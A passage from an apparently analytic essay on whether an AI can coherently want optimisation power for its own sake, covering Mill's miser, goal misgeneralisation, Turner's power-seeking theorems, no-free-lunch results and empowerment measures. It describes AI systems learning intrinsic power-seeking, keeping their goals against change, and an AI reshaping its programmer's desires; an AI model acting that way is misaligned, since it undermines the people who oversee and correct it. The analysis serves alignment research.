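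This seems to concern only whether the goal is justified, not whether an agent can have it. It applies equally to happiness, health and every other final goal, as Yudkowsky accepts, because any argument for changing one's values must appeal to something one already cares about. An agent could still want knowledge or security, just as Yudkowsky's fictional Pebblesorters can want heaps with a prime number of pebbles.

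Hollerith's appeal to simplicity has the same weakness. He compared his preference for simple goals to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, and said his preference was no less stable. But we can test simple explanations against later observations, and we have no similar test for simple goals. Hollerith himself says that beliefs about what should be do not require evidence. Simplicity alone would not select his goal either, because a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, leaving an agent indifferent to everything, is even simpler.

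In a later joint comment, Salamon and Rayhawk were more sympathetic to the search for a goal that isn't arbitrary. They thought that if a well-formed goal of this kind exists, people might reach it by paths other than Hollerith's unusual one. They gave a probability of perhaps 10% that 95% of people would converge on the goal under some reasonable account of what they would want if they knew more and thought faster. They suggested that such an account might give extra weight to whatever makes people appreciate the integers or the board game Go. Even if they are right that people could come to share the goal, their argument assumes that someone can state it clearly.

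Carl also objected that almost every agent has an instrumental reason not to let its goals turn into goal system zero, an instance of what Bostrom later called goal-content integrity. Hollerith answered that the same is true of nearly every goal system one might recommend, including coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. That is a fair answer for Hollerith, whose case rests on simplicity, but it would not have helped Roko, who argued from what most agents do. Most agents try to keep their final goals, so Roko's own method counts against the change he proposed.

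### What Roko conceded

After long thought, Roko wrote that the criticism was largely correct. He said that finding universal values compelling was itself a preference, which one could in principle reject, and that the concept of "objective morality" was nonsense. He thought the idea of "objectively canonical" values, meaning values that some feature of the world singles out, could probably be saved, but he asked who would care, adding that Hollerith apparently still did.

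Roko still defended the project as a useful exercise. He thought it had clearly stated a theme he found throughout transhumanist thought, which he called "techno-worship", so Yudkowsky's criticism of him now applied to that theme too. Before conceding, he had also said that he would not put any brand-new philosophical idea into the goals of a self-improving AI. He thought this would be far too dangerous and that designers should concentrate on values people already have.

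His concession was about reasons for adopting the goal. It does not imply that an agent that already wanted knowledge and security for their own sake would be confused, and an agent might come to want them without any argument.

### How means become ends without an argument

John Stuart Mill describes such a process in the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861). He says that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and is worth only what it will buy. Yet many people come to want money for itself. Their desire to possess it is often stronger than their desire to use it, and may keep growing as their desires for the things it could buy fade. Mill says much the same of power and fame, except that these also give some immediate pleasure. He thinks they attract us mainly because they help us enormously in getting other things, and that we come to desire them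 directly because we associate them so strongly with everything else we want.

Mill needed this account to defend his claim that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end. An opponent might object that some people want virtue for its own sake. Mill replies that virtue can become a part of their happiness, as money has become a part of the miser's. Whether or not that rescues his theory, the miser's money is a good example of a means that has become an end. The miser did not reason from the usefulness of coins to their value as an end, which would have been a mistake. His goal is also clear, because he can count coins without deciding what to buy.

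Evolution produces similar results over many generations. A taste for food spread because animals that ate survived to reproduce, but people now want food for its own sake, usually without thinking about their descendants. Individuals did not have to change their own goals for this to happen, because a process outside them shaped what they wanted.

Training an AI system is also a process of this kind. Alexander Turner, whose theorem about keeping options open was criticised by Thorstad, argued in *Intrinsic Power-Seeking* (2024) that training could produce systems that seek power for its own sake. If gaining resources or access helps with many different training tasks, training may repeatedly strengthen the system's inclination to gain them. The system could then keep that inclination where it serves no further purpose. This doesn't require the system to work out that power is useful, or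 to find Roko's argument convincing.

Which goal an agent learns depends largely on whether its training includes cases in which pursuing the means fails to achieve the end. In the build-or-harvest example, trainers who rewarded growth in capacity during the first eight periods and ignored the rest could not tell the medicine-maker from the agent that wants only capacity, and might produce either. If they rewarded only the doses delivered by the end of the tenth period, the agent that wants only capacity would score nothing, and training would work against it.

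Langosco and colleagues observed a small case of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent in mazes where it earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting more keys than it could use. It had learned to value keys in themselves, although collecting them had never earned it a reward.

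An agent can recognise and collect keys without considering what they are for, as the miser does with coins. A system trained on thousands of tasks would encounter many means, such as money, passwords and computing time. It might come to value each one separately, or it might develop a general preference for being well placed to do things. We cannot learn which is more likely from an experiment with a single kind of key.

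## A goal defined only by itself

The miser can count coins, but an agent that wants optimisation power needs a ranking of outcomes before it can measure how much it has. It might try to get that ranking from its own values, while valuing only its power to get what it values. This is the purest form of the reflexive goal, since it refers to nothing outside the agent, such as medicine or knowledge.

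### Chains of purposes

Aristotle discusses a similar case in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Book I, chapter 2). He writes that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity and our desire would be empty and vain. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the shopper's chain of purposes ends because the shopper wants the chocolate for its own sake.

Aristotle goes on to speak of a single chief good. Elizabeth Anscombe objected in *Intention* (1957) that even if every chain of purposes ends somewhere, they need not all end in the same place. For the present question, at least one end is enough. A chain can fail to have one by going on forever or by returning to its starting point. The pure power-seeker's chain returns at once, because the power-seeker wants power in order to get what it values, and what it values is power.

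Yudkowsky's *Passing the Recursive Buck* (2008) describes the same pattern in explanations. Someone runs into a burning orphanage to save a child and later wonders what made the decision. Empathy alone can't explain it, because the rescuer would have let the orphanage burn to disarm a nuclear weapon next door. No other single motive seems decisive either, so the rescuer imagines an additional self that chose between the motives. But that self's choice also needs an explanation. Yudkowsky parodies the pattern by advising that one stops passing the buck with a buck-stopping trick, which takes buck-stopping talent, which comes from practice at stopping bucks.

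He advises looking for something that can perform the function by itself. The visual cortex processes what the eyes send in, so no little person inside the head is needed to watch it. For goals, the equivalent would be something the agent wants for its own sake.

However, an endless chain is not a contradiction. According to the essay, hardly anyone answers the question of the first cause with an infinite hierarchy of gods, each created by another, but a reader replied that several Mormons they knew believed this. We need to work out what the pure power-seeker would prefer to find out whether its desire is empty, as Aristotle's remark suggests.

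### A calculator that is always right

Yudkowsky's *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) describes two calculators. When someone presses "2", "+" and "3", the first tries to compute 2 + 3, while the second tries to compute its own output for those keys. The first is right only if it returns 5, but the second is right whatever it returns, even 7 or 400. The sentence "This sentence is true" is similar, since we can call it either true or false without contradicting ourselves.

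The calculators were part of an exchange with the philosopher Toby Ord, who had asked whether Yudkowsky's view was that "I should do X" means "I would attempt X if I were fully informed". Yudkowsky said no. He thought people deciding what is right are asking a fixed question, about things like how to keep their friends from harm and how everyone can have more fun. If the question were only "What will I decide to do?", any decision would be right as soon as they made it.

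He describes an AI whose makers want it to do what its programmer wants. It assigns a utility of 20 to a world where the programmer weakly desires X and there are 20 units of X, and 60 to one where the programmer strongly desires Y and there are 30 units of Y. If X is hard to get and Y (which might be iron atoms) is easy, the AI will change the programmer into someone who strongly wants Y, then supply plenty of it. Capping the utility doesn't help, because the AI still has reason to make the programmer want whatever it can most reliably provide. Forbidding it to change the programmer would also prevent it from talking to them, since conversation changes people.

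One commenter suggested that the AI should treat the programmer's desires as fixed and count only changes in what exists. This would turn the second kind of calculator into the first, although Yudkowsky warns against expecting such patches to work. Even if it fails for this AI, the programmer has desires that could be held fixed, whereas the pure power-seeker has none, because it values only its power to satisfy whatever desires it has.

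### Every ranking confirms itself

Suppose there are four possible outcomes, A, B, C and D, of equal size. Let the value the agent gives each outcome be that outcome's score on Yudkowsky's measure, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of outcomes that rank at least as high. We need a ranking to calculate the scores, but the ranking depends on the scores, so we have to guess a ranking and check whether the scores reproduce it.

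If we guess that A is the best of four outcomes, followed by B, C and D, then only one outcome in four ranks at least as high as A, so A scores 2 bits. Two rank at least as high as B, which scores 1 bit. Three rank at least as high as C, which scores about 0.415 bits, and all four rank at least as high as D, which scores 0. Sorting the outcomes by score gives A, B, C, D again, so the guess was correct, but every other guess would be correct too.

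| Ranking we guess | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Score of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C, then D | 2 | 1 | 0.415 | 0 |
| D, then C, then B, then A | 0 | 0.415 | 1 | 2 |
| A and B tied, then C and D tied | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All four tied | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The higher an outcome ranks, the fewer outcomes rank at least as high, and the higher its score. Tied outcomes get equal scores. Ordering the outcomes by score therefore gives back the ranking we started with, whatever it was. Four outcomes can be ranked in 24 ways without ties and 75 ways if we allow them. All 75 satisfy the definition, so it gives the agent no basis for choosing between them.

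The definition determines how the agent would gamble, but not which outcomes it would prefer. Under any strict ranking of the four outcomes, the best is worth 2, the second 1 and the worst 0. The agent would therefore be indifferent between getting its second choice for certain and tossing a fair coin between its first choice and its last.

If a further rule selects one of the 75 rankings and treats the four outcomes alike, it must select the one in which all four are tied, because only that ranking stays the same however we swap the labels. Any reason for selecting a ranking with A on top would, with the labels A and D swapped, be an equally good reason for selecting one with D on top. An agent that ranks all four outcomes equally doesn't care which of them happens.

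The rule could favour some rankings over others if the outcomes had different probabilities. Suppose that without any optimisation A would happen 70% of the time, B 20%, C 9% and D 1%. An outcome alone at the top of the ranking would score about 0.5 bits if it were A and 6.6 bits if it were D. An agent that adopts whichever ranking allows the highest score will therefore put D on top. But this choice comes from an additional rule that favours improbable outcomes, and an agent could be given that preference without any mention of its optimisation power.

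A randomly chosen ranking would also give the agent a goal, though probably a useless one if there were many outcomes. The panel of ten switches has 1,024 settings, and identifying one strict ranking of them takes about 8,770 bits on average. Very few of these rankings have a short description like "more switches on is better".

*Measuring Optimization Power* gives a physical reason why this matters. Forcing a switch into the right position means getting rid of one bit of entropy, for example by radiating a photon of waste heat. We can ignore the photon because we care about the switch, not the heat. If someone's preferences were maximally disordered and covered every detail of the world, the second law of thermodynamics would make optimisation impossible. An agent that picked a random ranking of all those details would very probably have such preferences, and so would have hardly any power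 to reach its target.

An agent that wants only power can have any preferences, but the opposite goal has only one solution. Suppose an agent values each outcome at minus its score, so that it wants to be as poor an optimiser as it can. If it ranked A above B, A would have the higher score and therefore the lower value, which contradicts the ranking. The same is true of every pair of outcomes, so the agent must be indifferent between them all.

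### When value lies only in what comes next

Yudkowsky's measure scores an outcome that has already happened. But we usually think of power as belonging to a position, such as having money in the bank or a well-placed rook. We can define the pure goal in this way too. Let the agent move from state to state, and let the value of each state be γ times the best expected value it can reach at the next step:

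V(s) = γ × max E[V(s′)]

Here s is the present state, s′ is the next one, E is the average over chance outcomes, and "max" means the agent picks the action with the highest average. The factor γ is the discount from the medicine example. Nothing else has value, so a state is good only if it leads to other good states.

Let γ be 0.9, and suppose that the most valuable state is worth 10. Its value must be 0.9 times that of the best state the agent can reach from it. No state is worth more than 10, so this is at most 9, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out any positive maximum, and a similar one works for negative values. If the worst state were worth −10, the best state the agent could reach from it would be worth at least −10, so the worst state would have to be worth at least −9. Every state must therefore be worth 0. The proof for infinitely many states is similar,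 provided the values all stay within some fixed limits.

Without that restriction, an endless chain of states can have other values. If the first state is worth 1 and each later state is worth one-ninth more than the one before, the second is worth about 1.11, the third about 1.23 and the hundred-and-first about 37,600. Each state is worth 0.9 times the next, as the equation requires, yet none of them yields anything. The price of a share that never pays a dividend can behave like this during a bubble, when each buyer pays only for the prospect of selling at a higher price. The agent would resemble the endless builder, except that it would have no harvest to postpone. The starting value is also arbitrary, since multiplying every number in the chain by seven gives another solution.

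Setting γ to 1 removes the discount and brings back the problem of the calculator. Suppose an agent is in a corridor with two doors, each leading to a room it can never leave. The equation requires a room's value to equal its own value at the next step, so any number works. If the left room is worth 5 and the right room 3, the corridor is worth 5 and the agent goes left. If we swap the two numbers, the equation still holds, but the agent goes right.

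The pure goal is therefore either empty or arbitrary, and it can be coherent in one sense but not in another. With γ below 1 and bounded values, the goal is well-defined because exactly one ranking fits it, but that ranking treats all outcomes as equal, so the goal is literally "empty", to use Aristotle's word. With γ at 1, or on Yudkowsky's measure, the goal isn't well-defined, because many rankings fit it. Every solution is consistent, since a utility function represents each one, including the one that gives every outcome the same value.

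### Adding something to want

The remedy is to give the agent some reward that does not depend on its power. Write R(s) for the reward it gets in state s, so that the equation becomes

V(s) = R(s) + γ × max E[V(s′)]

Suppose the left room produces one dose of medicine per period, the right room produces nothing, and γ is 0.9 again. The left room is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. The right room is worth 0, so the agent goes left, and the corridor is worth 0.9 × 10, or 9.

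With bounded rewards and γ below 1, these are the only bounded values that fit. Suppose two people propose different bounded values, and let d be the largest gap between their values for any state. They agree about the rewards, so they can disagree about a state only because they disagree about the states that follow it. That disagreement is at most d, and multiplying by γ reduces it to at most 0.9d. So d is no more than 0.9d, which means it must be zero. The solution is the ordinary value function of reinforcement learning, the field in which researchers train agents by rewarding them. It gives the total discounted reward an agent can expect from each state if it acts as well as possible.

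With γ at 1, a reward is enough only under further conditions. For example, if the agent is certain to reach an end after which nothing counts, one can work backwards from there. The reward must also differ between outcomes the agent can influence. If both rooms and the corridor produced one dose per period, all three would be worth 10, and the agent would again have no reason to choose either door.

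The agent would still go left if the reward were tiny. If the left room produced only a thousandth of a dose per period, it would be worth 0.01 and the corridor 0.009. The pure goal made every state worth 0, so the slightest other preference determines everything the agent does. A program told only to become a better optimiser might have a trivial bias, such as a slight preference for shorter code. If it interpreted its instruction as the pure goal, that bias would determine all its plans.

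The corridor has a value of 9 although it produces no medicine. Similarly, *Measuring Optimization Power* notes that we can regard a Toyota Corolla as optimised, relative to a final utility function, without attaching much final value to the car. The agent in the corridor makes exactly the same choices as an agent that values only medicine, because an ordinary planner already takes account of what each position leads to. So we can explain its choices without saying that it also values its power to get what it values. This is the kind of reduction that the philosopher in Yudkowsky's story failed to give.

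An agent that gives power more weight than an ordinary planner does is just a more patient planner. If the agent multiplies the value of its next position by an additional 1 + w, where w measures its love of power, the equation keeps the same form, with γ(1 + w) in place of γ. If γ is 0.9 and w is 10%, the new factor is 0.99, and the agent behaves exactly like a medicine-maker that discounts the future by only 1% per period.

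That patience affects how much the agent improves itself. When the discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the gain needed to justify delaying work by one period for an upgrade falls from about 11% to about 1%. The self-optimising compiler, whose second pass gains 3%, would now make that pass before starting work. If w rises to one-ninth or more, the discount factor reaches 1 and an endless supply of medicine no longer has a finite value. In all these cases, we can still describe the agent's goal in terms of medicine and discounting.

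### Wanting resistance

On one influential reading, Nietzsche's "will to power" depends on other goals, although it sounds like a human version of the pure goal. Bernard Reginster argues in *The Affirmation of Life* (2006) that it is a will to overcome resistance. Resistance depends on a desire that it frustrates. A wall, for example, is an obstacle only to someone who wants to be on the other side. Reginster therefore treats the will to power as a second-order desire, which a person can satisfy only by pursuing some specific first-order desire.

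He also finds the will to power paradoxical, because satisfying it brings dissatisfaction. Once people have overcome the resistance, they have nothing left to overcome and look for a new challenge. A climber who wanted only to be at the summit would be content to take a cable car, but one with the will to power wants to get there by a difficult route and afterwards looks for a harder mountain.

The goal can still be coherent. Suppose an agent wants to solve puzzles and gets credit equal to the difficulty of each one it solves. It can attempt a puzzle of difficulty 1, 5 or 20, with success chances of 100%, 80% and 10%. The expected credits are 1, 4 and 2, so it tries the puzzle of difficulty 5. If it improves until its chances are 100%, 100% and 50%, the expected credits become 1, 5 and 10, and it switches to the puzzle of difficulty 20. The agent therefore has a reason to become a better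 optimiser and a definite idea of what improvement means.

The example works because it includes a supply of puzzles, a fact about what counts as solving them, and a scale of difficulty. If a puzzle's difficulty is fixed, the agent should welcome any improvement in its abilities. But resistance in Reginster's sense seems to be relative to the person who meets it. If so, an agent that became able to solve every puzzle at once would find no resistance anywhere, and it would have reason to refuse that upgrade unless harder puzzles were available. On this reading, the will to power is a poor match for the instruction "become a better optimiser", because an agent with that will values the struggle, which greater capacity may end.

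### Goals that other goals satisfy

David Schmidtz describes a different dependence in *Choosing Ends* (1994). He calls an end "maieutic", from the Greek word for midwifery, if a person achieves it by acquiring other ends. For instance, someone may want to settle on a career without yet wanting any particular one. They could achieve that end by becoming a doctor and coming to care about healing people for its own sake.

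Schmidtz tries to explain how people can choose final ends rationally, which seems impossible if reasoning only finds means to ends they already have. He answers that a person can have one reason for adopting an end and another for pursuing it. A student might adopt medicine as an end in order to have a career, and later, as a doctor, treat patients so that they will recover. If the patients turned out to be actors, a doctor who had wanted only an occupation would lose nothing, but one who had come to care about healing would be dismayed.

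Harry Frankfurt makes a related argument in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992). An activity can be useful only if it serves some end, so people without final ends would have nothing useful to do, and their lives would be meaningless. Final ends are useful to have because they make purposeful activity possible. Frankfurt concludes that ends can get some of their value from the means to them, whereas philosophers usually suppose that only means get their value this way, from the ends they serve. When deciding what to live for, it therefore makes sense to consider what sort of activity an end would involve, as well as how good it would be to achieve it. A worthy end that required almost no effort might leave a life nearly as empty as one with no final ends.

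This also looks circular, since the activity matters because it serves an end, and the end matters partly because it makes the activity possible. If nothing else determined which ends matter, any end would do, just as any ranking of the four outcomes would. But people have interests, talents and wants they did not choose. Some pursuits hold our interest for decades, while others bore us within a week. We enjoy using our talents, and we want food and company whether or not we have decided to. These facts make some ends better than others at giving us something to live for.

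A maieutic end is therefore coherent, but it is only as definite as the standard for judging the ends that would satisfy it. "Find a career that pays well and lets me work with children" narrows the choice a good deal. "Have some end and achieve it" hardly narrows it at all, since an agent could satisfy it by coming to want whatever is already happening, doing to itself what Yudkowsky's AI did to its programmer.

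A commenter on *Morality as Fixed Computation* pointed out that people do something like this. Ascetics train themselves to live simply, and few of us would turn down a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another reader replied that these people change only their instrumental values, not their final ones. That seems right about the pill, because someone who takes it wanted both health and pleasure all along. It may also be right about many ascetics, if they want peace of mind. In each case the person judges the new desire by something they already care about.

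The program with the single instruction could interpret "become a better optimiser" as a maieutic end, meaning "find a target and become good at reaching it". This is probably the most sensible interpretation. But the program has no talents it enjoys using and no fear of boredom, so it would still need a standard for choosing between delivery routes and medicines. If its makers supplied that standard and the program settled on medicines for their own sake, improving itself would again be a means to an end, and it would choose between the two rewrites in the same way as the drug company's program.

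## Measuring optimisation power without naming a goal

An agent that values only its own power cannot rank outcomes by that value alone, but it may not need to. It might average its success over all possible targets, or measure how much it can affect the world, regardless of what the effects are for. If some such measure treated all targets alike, "become a better optimiser" could mean "raise this number", and the program with two possible rewrites would only have to calculate which one scores higher.

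### A tie between all search methods

The simplest average gives every target the same weight. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, showed that on this average no search method is better than any other. Their setting has a finite list of candidates, such as possible drugs, and a finite set of scores that a candidate can get. A target is a function f that gives each candidate a score. A search method tests m different candidates one at a time and can use the results so far to choose the next. Let Φ be any measure of how good the results are. For any two methods A and B,

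Σ E(Φ | f, m, A) = Σ E(Φ | f, m, B)

where E is the expected value and both sums run over every possible target.

Suppose three closed boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, which gives eight possible cases, and a method succeeds if it finds a 1. A simple method opens the first two boxes. A more elaborate method opens the first box, then the second if it found a 1 or the third if it found a 0. The simple method fails in the two cases where the first and second boxes both hold 0, and the elaborate method fails in the two where the first and third both hold 0, so each succeeds in six cases out of eight. The elaborate method gains nothing because, when all eight cases count equally, the number in the first box carries no information about the others.

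The program's two rewrites therefore tie if they differ only in how they search, because the one that is better at delivery routes loses on other targets exactly what it gains on routes. But the theorem compares methods that make the same number of tests, and more tests give better results. Opening one box finds a 1 in 50% of cases, opening two finds one in 75%, and opening all three finds one in 87.5%. To get the highest average, a program would avoid testing the same candidate twice and run as many tests as possible, which takes more time and faster computers. Nothing else about how it searched would affect the average, so with equal weights the reflexive goal reduces to the computer hoarder's goal.

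But equal weights are hard to defend. When the list of candidates is long, nearly all the functions in the sum have no pattern, like the random rankings of the switch panel. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition for a tie over a finite set of targets. All the targets must be equally likely, and for each target in the set, the set must also contain every target produced by shuffling its scores among the candidates. Only a negligible share of sets have this property, and Igel and Toussaint consider it unlikely for problems that matter in practice. For instance, swapping two neighbouring stops on a delivery route usually changes its length only a little, and a random shuffle would destroy that regularity. For targets defined on the real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that ties occur only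 in a few extreme cases.

Some search methods are therefore better than others on the problems people have, but to say which ones, we need to give some targets more weight than others. Averaging over all possible ways of assigning the weights doesn't help, because all methods then tie again. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) proves that a method that does particularly well under some sets of weights must do correspondingly badly under the rest.

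### Giving simple tasks more weight

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a principled set of weights. They took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they let simpler environments count for more. In the version used by Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, the score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

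The sum runs over a very broad class of environments ν that computers can describe. V(π, ν) is the discounted reward that the policy gets in environment ν, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much. Each environment has its own rewards, so a policy scores well by learning what is rewarded in each one and then achieving it.

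The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or more formally on the reference machine that runs it. This hardly matters for compressing data, because translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits. But in the formula for Υ, those bits are in an exponent. If one language has a built-in command for maps that shortens every delivery task by ten bits, delivery tasks get 1,024 times as much weight as they would without it. The choice of language could therefore determine whether the route-planning rewrite or the medicine-designing rewrite scores higher.

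Leike and Hutter show that any policy a computer can follow, such as doing nothing, can score as close to the maximum as one likes if the reference machine is chosen to suit it. They construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent sticks to the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after a single departure. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short description and therefore a very large weight. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed, has the highest possible score on the machine used to define it, but on some other machines it scores close to 0 while other policies score close to 1.

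Leike and Hutter concede that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to derive a definition from how easily machines simulate each other, but found that the long-run average he needed does not exist. We could instead require short translations to and from some standard machine, but we would have to choose the standard, and a badly biased machine can also have short translations. In one direction, a ten-bit translation is enough for a machine that makes AIXI obey an arbitrary policy for as long as AIXI expects that policy to earn more than a thousandth of the maximum reward.

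Fixing the machine makes the goal of raising Υ well-defined. Leike and Hutter point out that Υ equals the policy's expected reward in a single mixed environment, where chance decides which task the agent faces. A program with the goal of maximising Υ would therefore adopt the same policy as an ordinary reward-seeker about to be given a random task. Averaging a program's scores over a list of benchmark tasks also measures its expected reward on a random task, except that people choose the tasks and their weights.

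### Readiness for an unknown goal

Υ assesses a policy, but the measure of power in Turner and colleagues' theorem about keeping options open assesses a position. They define it in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) and call it POWER. It requires a probability distribution over reward functions R, and for a state s it is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the value of s, calculated as in the corridor example with R as the reward, and E averages over the distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets the reward of its present state whatever it does next. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average reward per step.

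The result depends on the distribution. Suppose option A leads to a choice between outcomes x and y, while option B leads only to z. Exactly one outcome is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. The agent learns which one is valuable after choosing A or B but before choosing between x and y. If each outcome is equally likely to be the valuable one, A has an expected value of 2/3 and B has 1/3. If z instead has a probability of 0.8 and x and y have 0.1 each, A has an expected value of 0.2 and B has 0.8, although neither option has changed.

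Even with equal probabilities, the comparison between A and B depends on how much each outcome would be worth when it is the valuable one. If z would be worth 5, and x and y still only 1, A is worth 2/3 and B is worth 5/3. But utilities have no natural unit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten, or adding 100 to each, leaves its choices the same. An average over medicine and delivery targets therefore depends on whether one dose counts for as much as one kilometre saved or as much as a thousand. If every utility is measured from the worst outcome, an option the post considers, then adding an imaginary terrible outcome with no chance of happening can push an agent's score as low as one likes.

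In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner says that what optimal policies tend to look like seems to depend on one's prior beliefs about the reward function. His theorem deals with this by shuffling the distribution. The probability of 0.8 can go to x, y or z. A is the better option in two of those three cases, so it wins for most ways of assigning the probabilities, but an agent that has to act needs one particular distribution. Turner's framework also allows a distribution that puts all the probability on one reward function. If that function rewards only medicine, POWER measures only how much medicine the agent can expect to make.

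Different distributions over goals may often agree in practice. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner describes experiments in which he penalised an agent for changing its own ability to pursue randomly generated goals. Later work in larger environments got good results with only one such goal. He explained informally that being able to do one thing often goes with being able to do another, since a dead agent can do neither and a faster one may do both better. This suggests a program could recognise many improvements without settling exactly which goals count. This correlation between abilities doesn't help when the program must choose between better routes and better medicines.

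The interview also suggests how an agent would behave if it wanted POWER itself. In one of Turner's test environments, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards the edge, and the agent gets no reward for intervening. Turner thinks an agent that tried to maximise or just maintain its power would prefer to stop the sushi from falling, because losing it would close off some possibilities, even though the agent has no plans for it.

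### Flexibility as uncertainty about future wants

A liking for options looks like a final goal of its own, but the economist David Kreps showed in 1979 that we can usually explain it as something more ordinary. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, an agent chooses a menu now and will choose one item from it later. The agent's ranking of menus is complete and transitive, and it meets two further conditions. Adding items never makes a menu worse. And if adding certain items to a menu brings no improvement, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first brings none either. Kreps proved that for a finite set of items there is then a list of possible future tastes, s, and a utility function U such that the agent ranks menus by

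value of menu = Σₛ max U(item, s)

For each taste, the formula takes the best item on the menu, and it adds up the results.

Suppose someone thinks a menu with only fish is exactly as good as a menu with only steak, and a menu with both is better than either. This person might value choice for its own sake, but someone who expects to want either fish or steak, and doesn't yet know which, would rank the menus the same way. If each of the two possible tastes is worth 1 when the restaurant can satisfy it, the single-dish menus are worth 1 each and the menu with both is worth 2.

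This reduction covers every taste for flexibility that meets the conditions. It also explains why the reversal could come from either the probabilities or the amounts at stake. A future taste that is half as likely but matters twice as much contributes the same to the sum, so we cannot infer from choices between menus whether the probabilities or the stakes are responsible.

The theorem doesn't cover what the agent does with its options afterwards. An agent preparing for an unknown goal will choose an outcome once it learns the goal, but an agent that wants POWER for its own sake might never choose. If this second agent can wait before choosing between x and y, and the three outcomes are equally likely to be valuable, waiting keeps it in a position worth 2/3, while moving on to x or y would put it in one worth 1/3. It would wait forever, even after learning that x is the valuable outcome,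 unless it then changed the distribution it used to calculate its POWER. For a single choice between positions, wanting POWER amounts to preparing for an unknown goal, but over time the two can lead to different behaviour.

### Counting the options

We might try to avoid choosing future tastes by asking how much choice a menu offers, regardless of whether anyone will want what is on it. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu examined this idea in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990). They imposed three conditions that seem neutral between the items:

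- All menus with a single item offer the same freedom.
- Two different items offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change how they compare.

The only transitive ranking that meets these conditions ranks menus by the number of items on them. A menu with only a ties with a menu with only b, so by the third condition {a, c} ties with {b, c}. Likewise, {c} ties with {d}, so {b, c} ties with {b, d}. By transitivity, {a, c} ties with {b, d}, and so any two menus with two items tie. The second condition makes {a, b} better than {a}, and adding c to both makes three items better than two. Continuing in this way gives the ranking for menus of every size.

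The ranking is less attractive than the conditions that lead to it. It gives a traveller who can choose between a train and a blue car as much freedom as one who can choose between a red car and a blue car. Pattanaik and Xu did not recommend the ranking, and they attributed this problem to the third condition, which ignores how similar the options are.

Counting also corresponds to a particular set of future tastes in Kreps's formula. If the agent has one possible taste for each item, wants only that item under that taste, and all the tastes matter equally, then the value of a menu is the number of items on it. This is why A beat B by 2/3 to 1/3 when x, y and z were equally likely. Counting therefore ranks menus as if every item were equally likely to be the only thing wanted, even though it seemed to ignore what anyone wants. It also requires someone to decide whether red and blue cars are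 two items or one.

### The useless dial

Empowerment comes closest to a measure with no goals in it. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can transmit to its own later observations. If A stands for the agent's actions over some period and S′ for what its sensors register at the end,

empowerment = max I(A; S′)

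I(A; S′) is the mutual information between the two, which is the average number of bits someone could learn about the actions by looking at the sensors. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes that if every action leads to the same next state, the agent has no control and its empowerment is zero. According to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), when there is no noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor states that the actions can produce.

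Suppose a dial has a million settings and a pointer that the agent can see, but isn't connected to anything. If the agent can set the dial without giving up any of its other actions, its empowerment rises by about 20 bits, because the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 19.9. A switch that decides whether a disease disappears has two settings, so it adds at most 1 bit. An agent that wanted only empowerment would give up the switch for the dial, then look for a second dial to gain another 20 bits.

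*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. It considers a robot that decides what a person will be able to control, but the arithmetic is the same when an agent decides for itself. In one example, the person has four possible goals and three time steps. The robot can give the person a board of seven useless toggles, of which the person can flip one or none at each step. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits. The robot can instead give the person an interface that achieves any of the four goals on request. The person can then reach one of four goals at one of three times, or never ask, which makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible sequences, or about 3.7 bits. The board gives the person far more empowerment, although the person can achieve nothing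 with it.

Information measures also ignore whether the agent gets what it tried to get. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare an interface that delivers either of two goals 90% of the time with a rewired version that always swaps the two. An observer who knows the wiring can learn 0.9 bits about the person's goal by watching either interface, but the person never succeeds with the second one. The useless toggles and the swapped wires are contrived, so the researchers also simulated 1,000 random environments that excluded both. Each had 50 states, and every outcome was a possible goal. Within an environment, the rank correlation between empowerment and a score based on how well the person could attain the goals averaged only 0.58, where 1 means perfect agreement.

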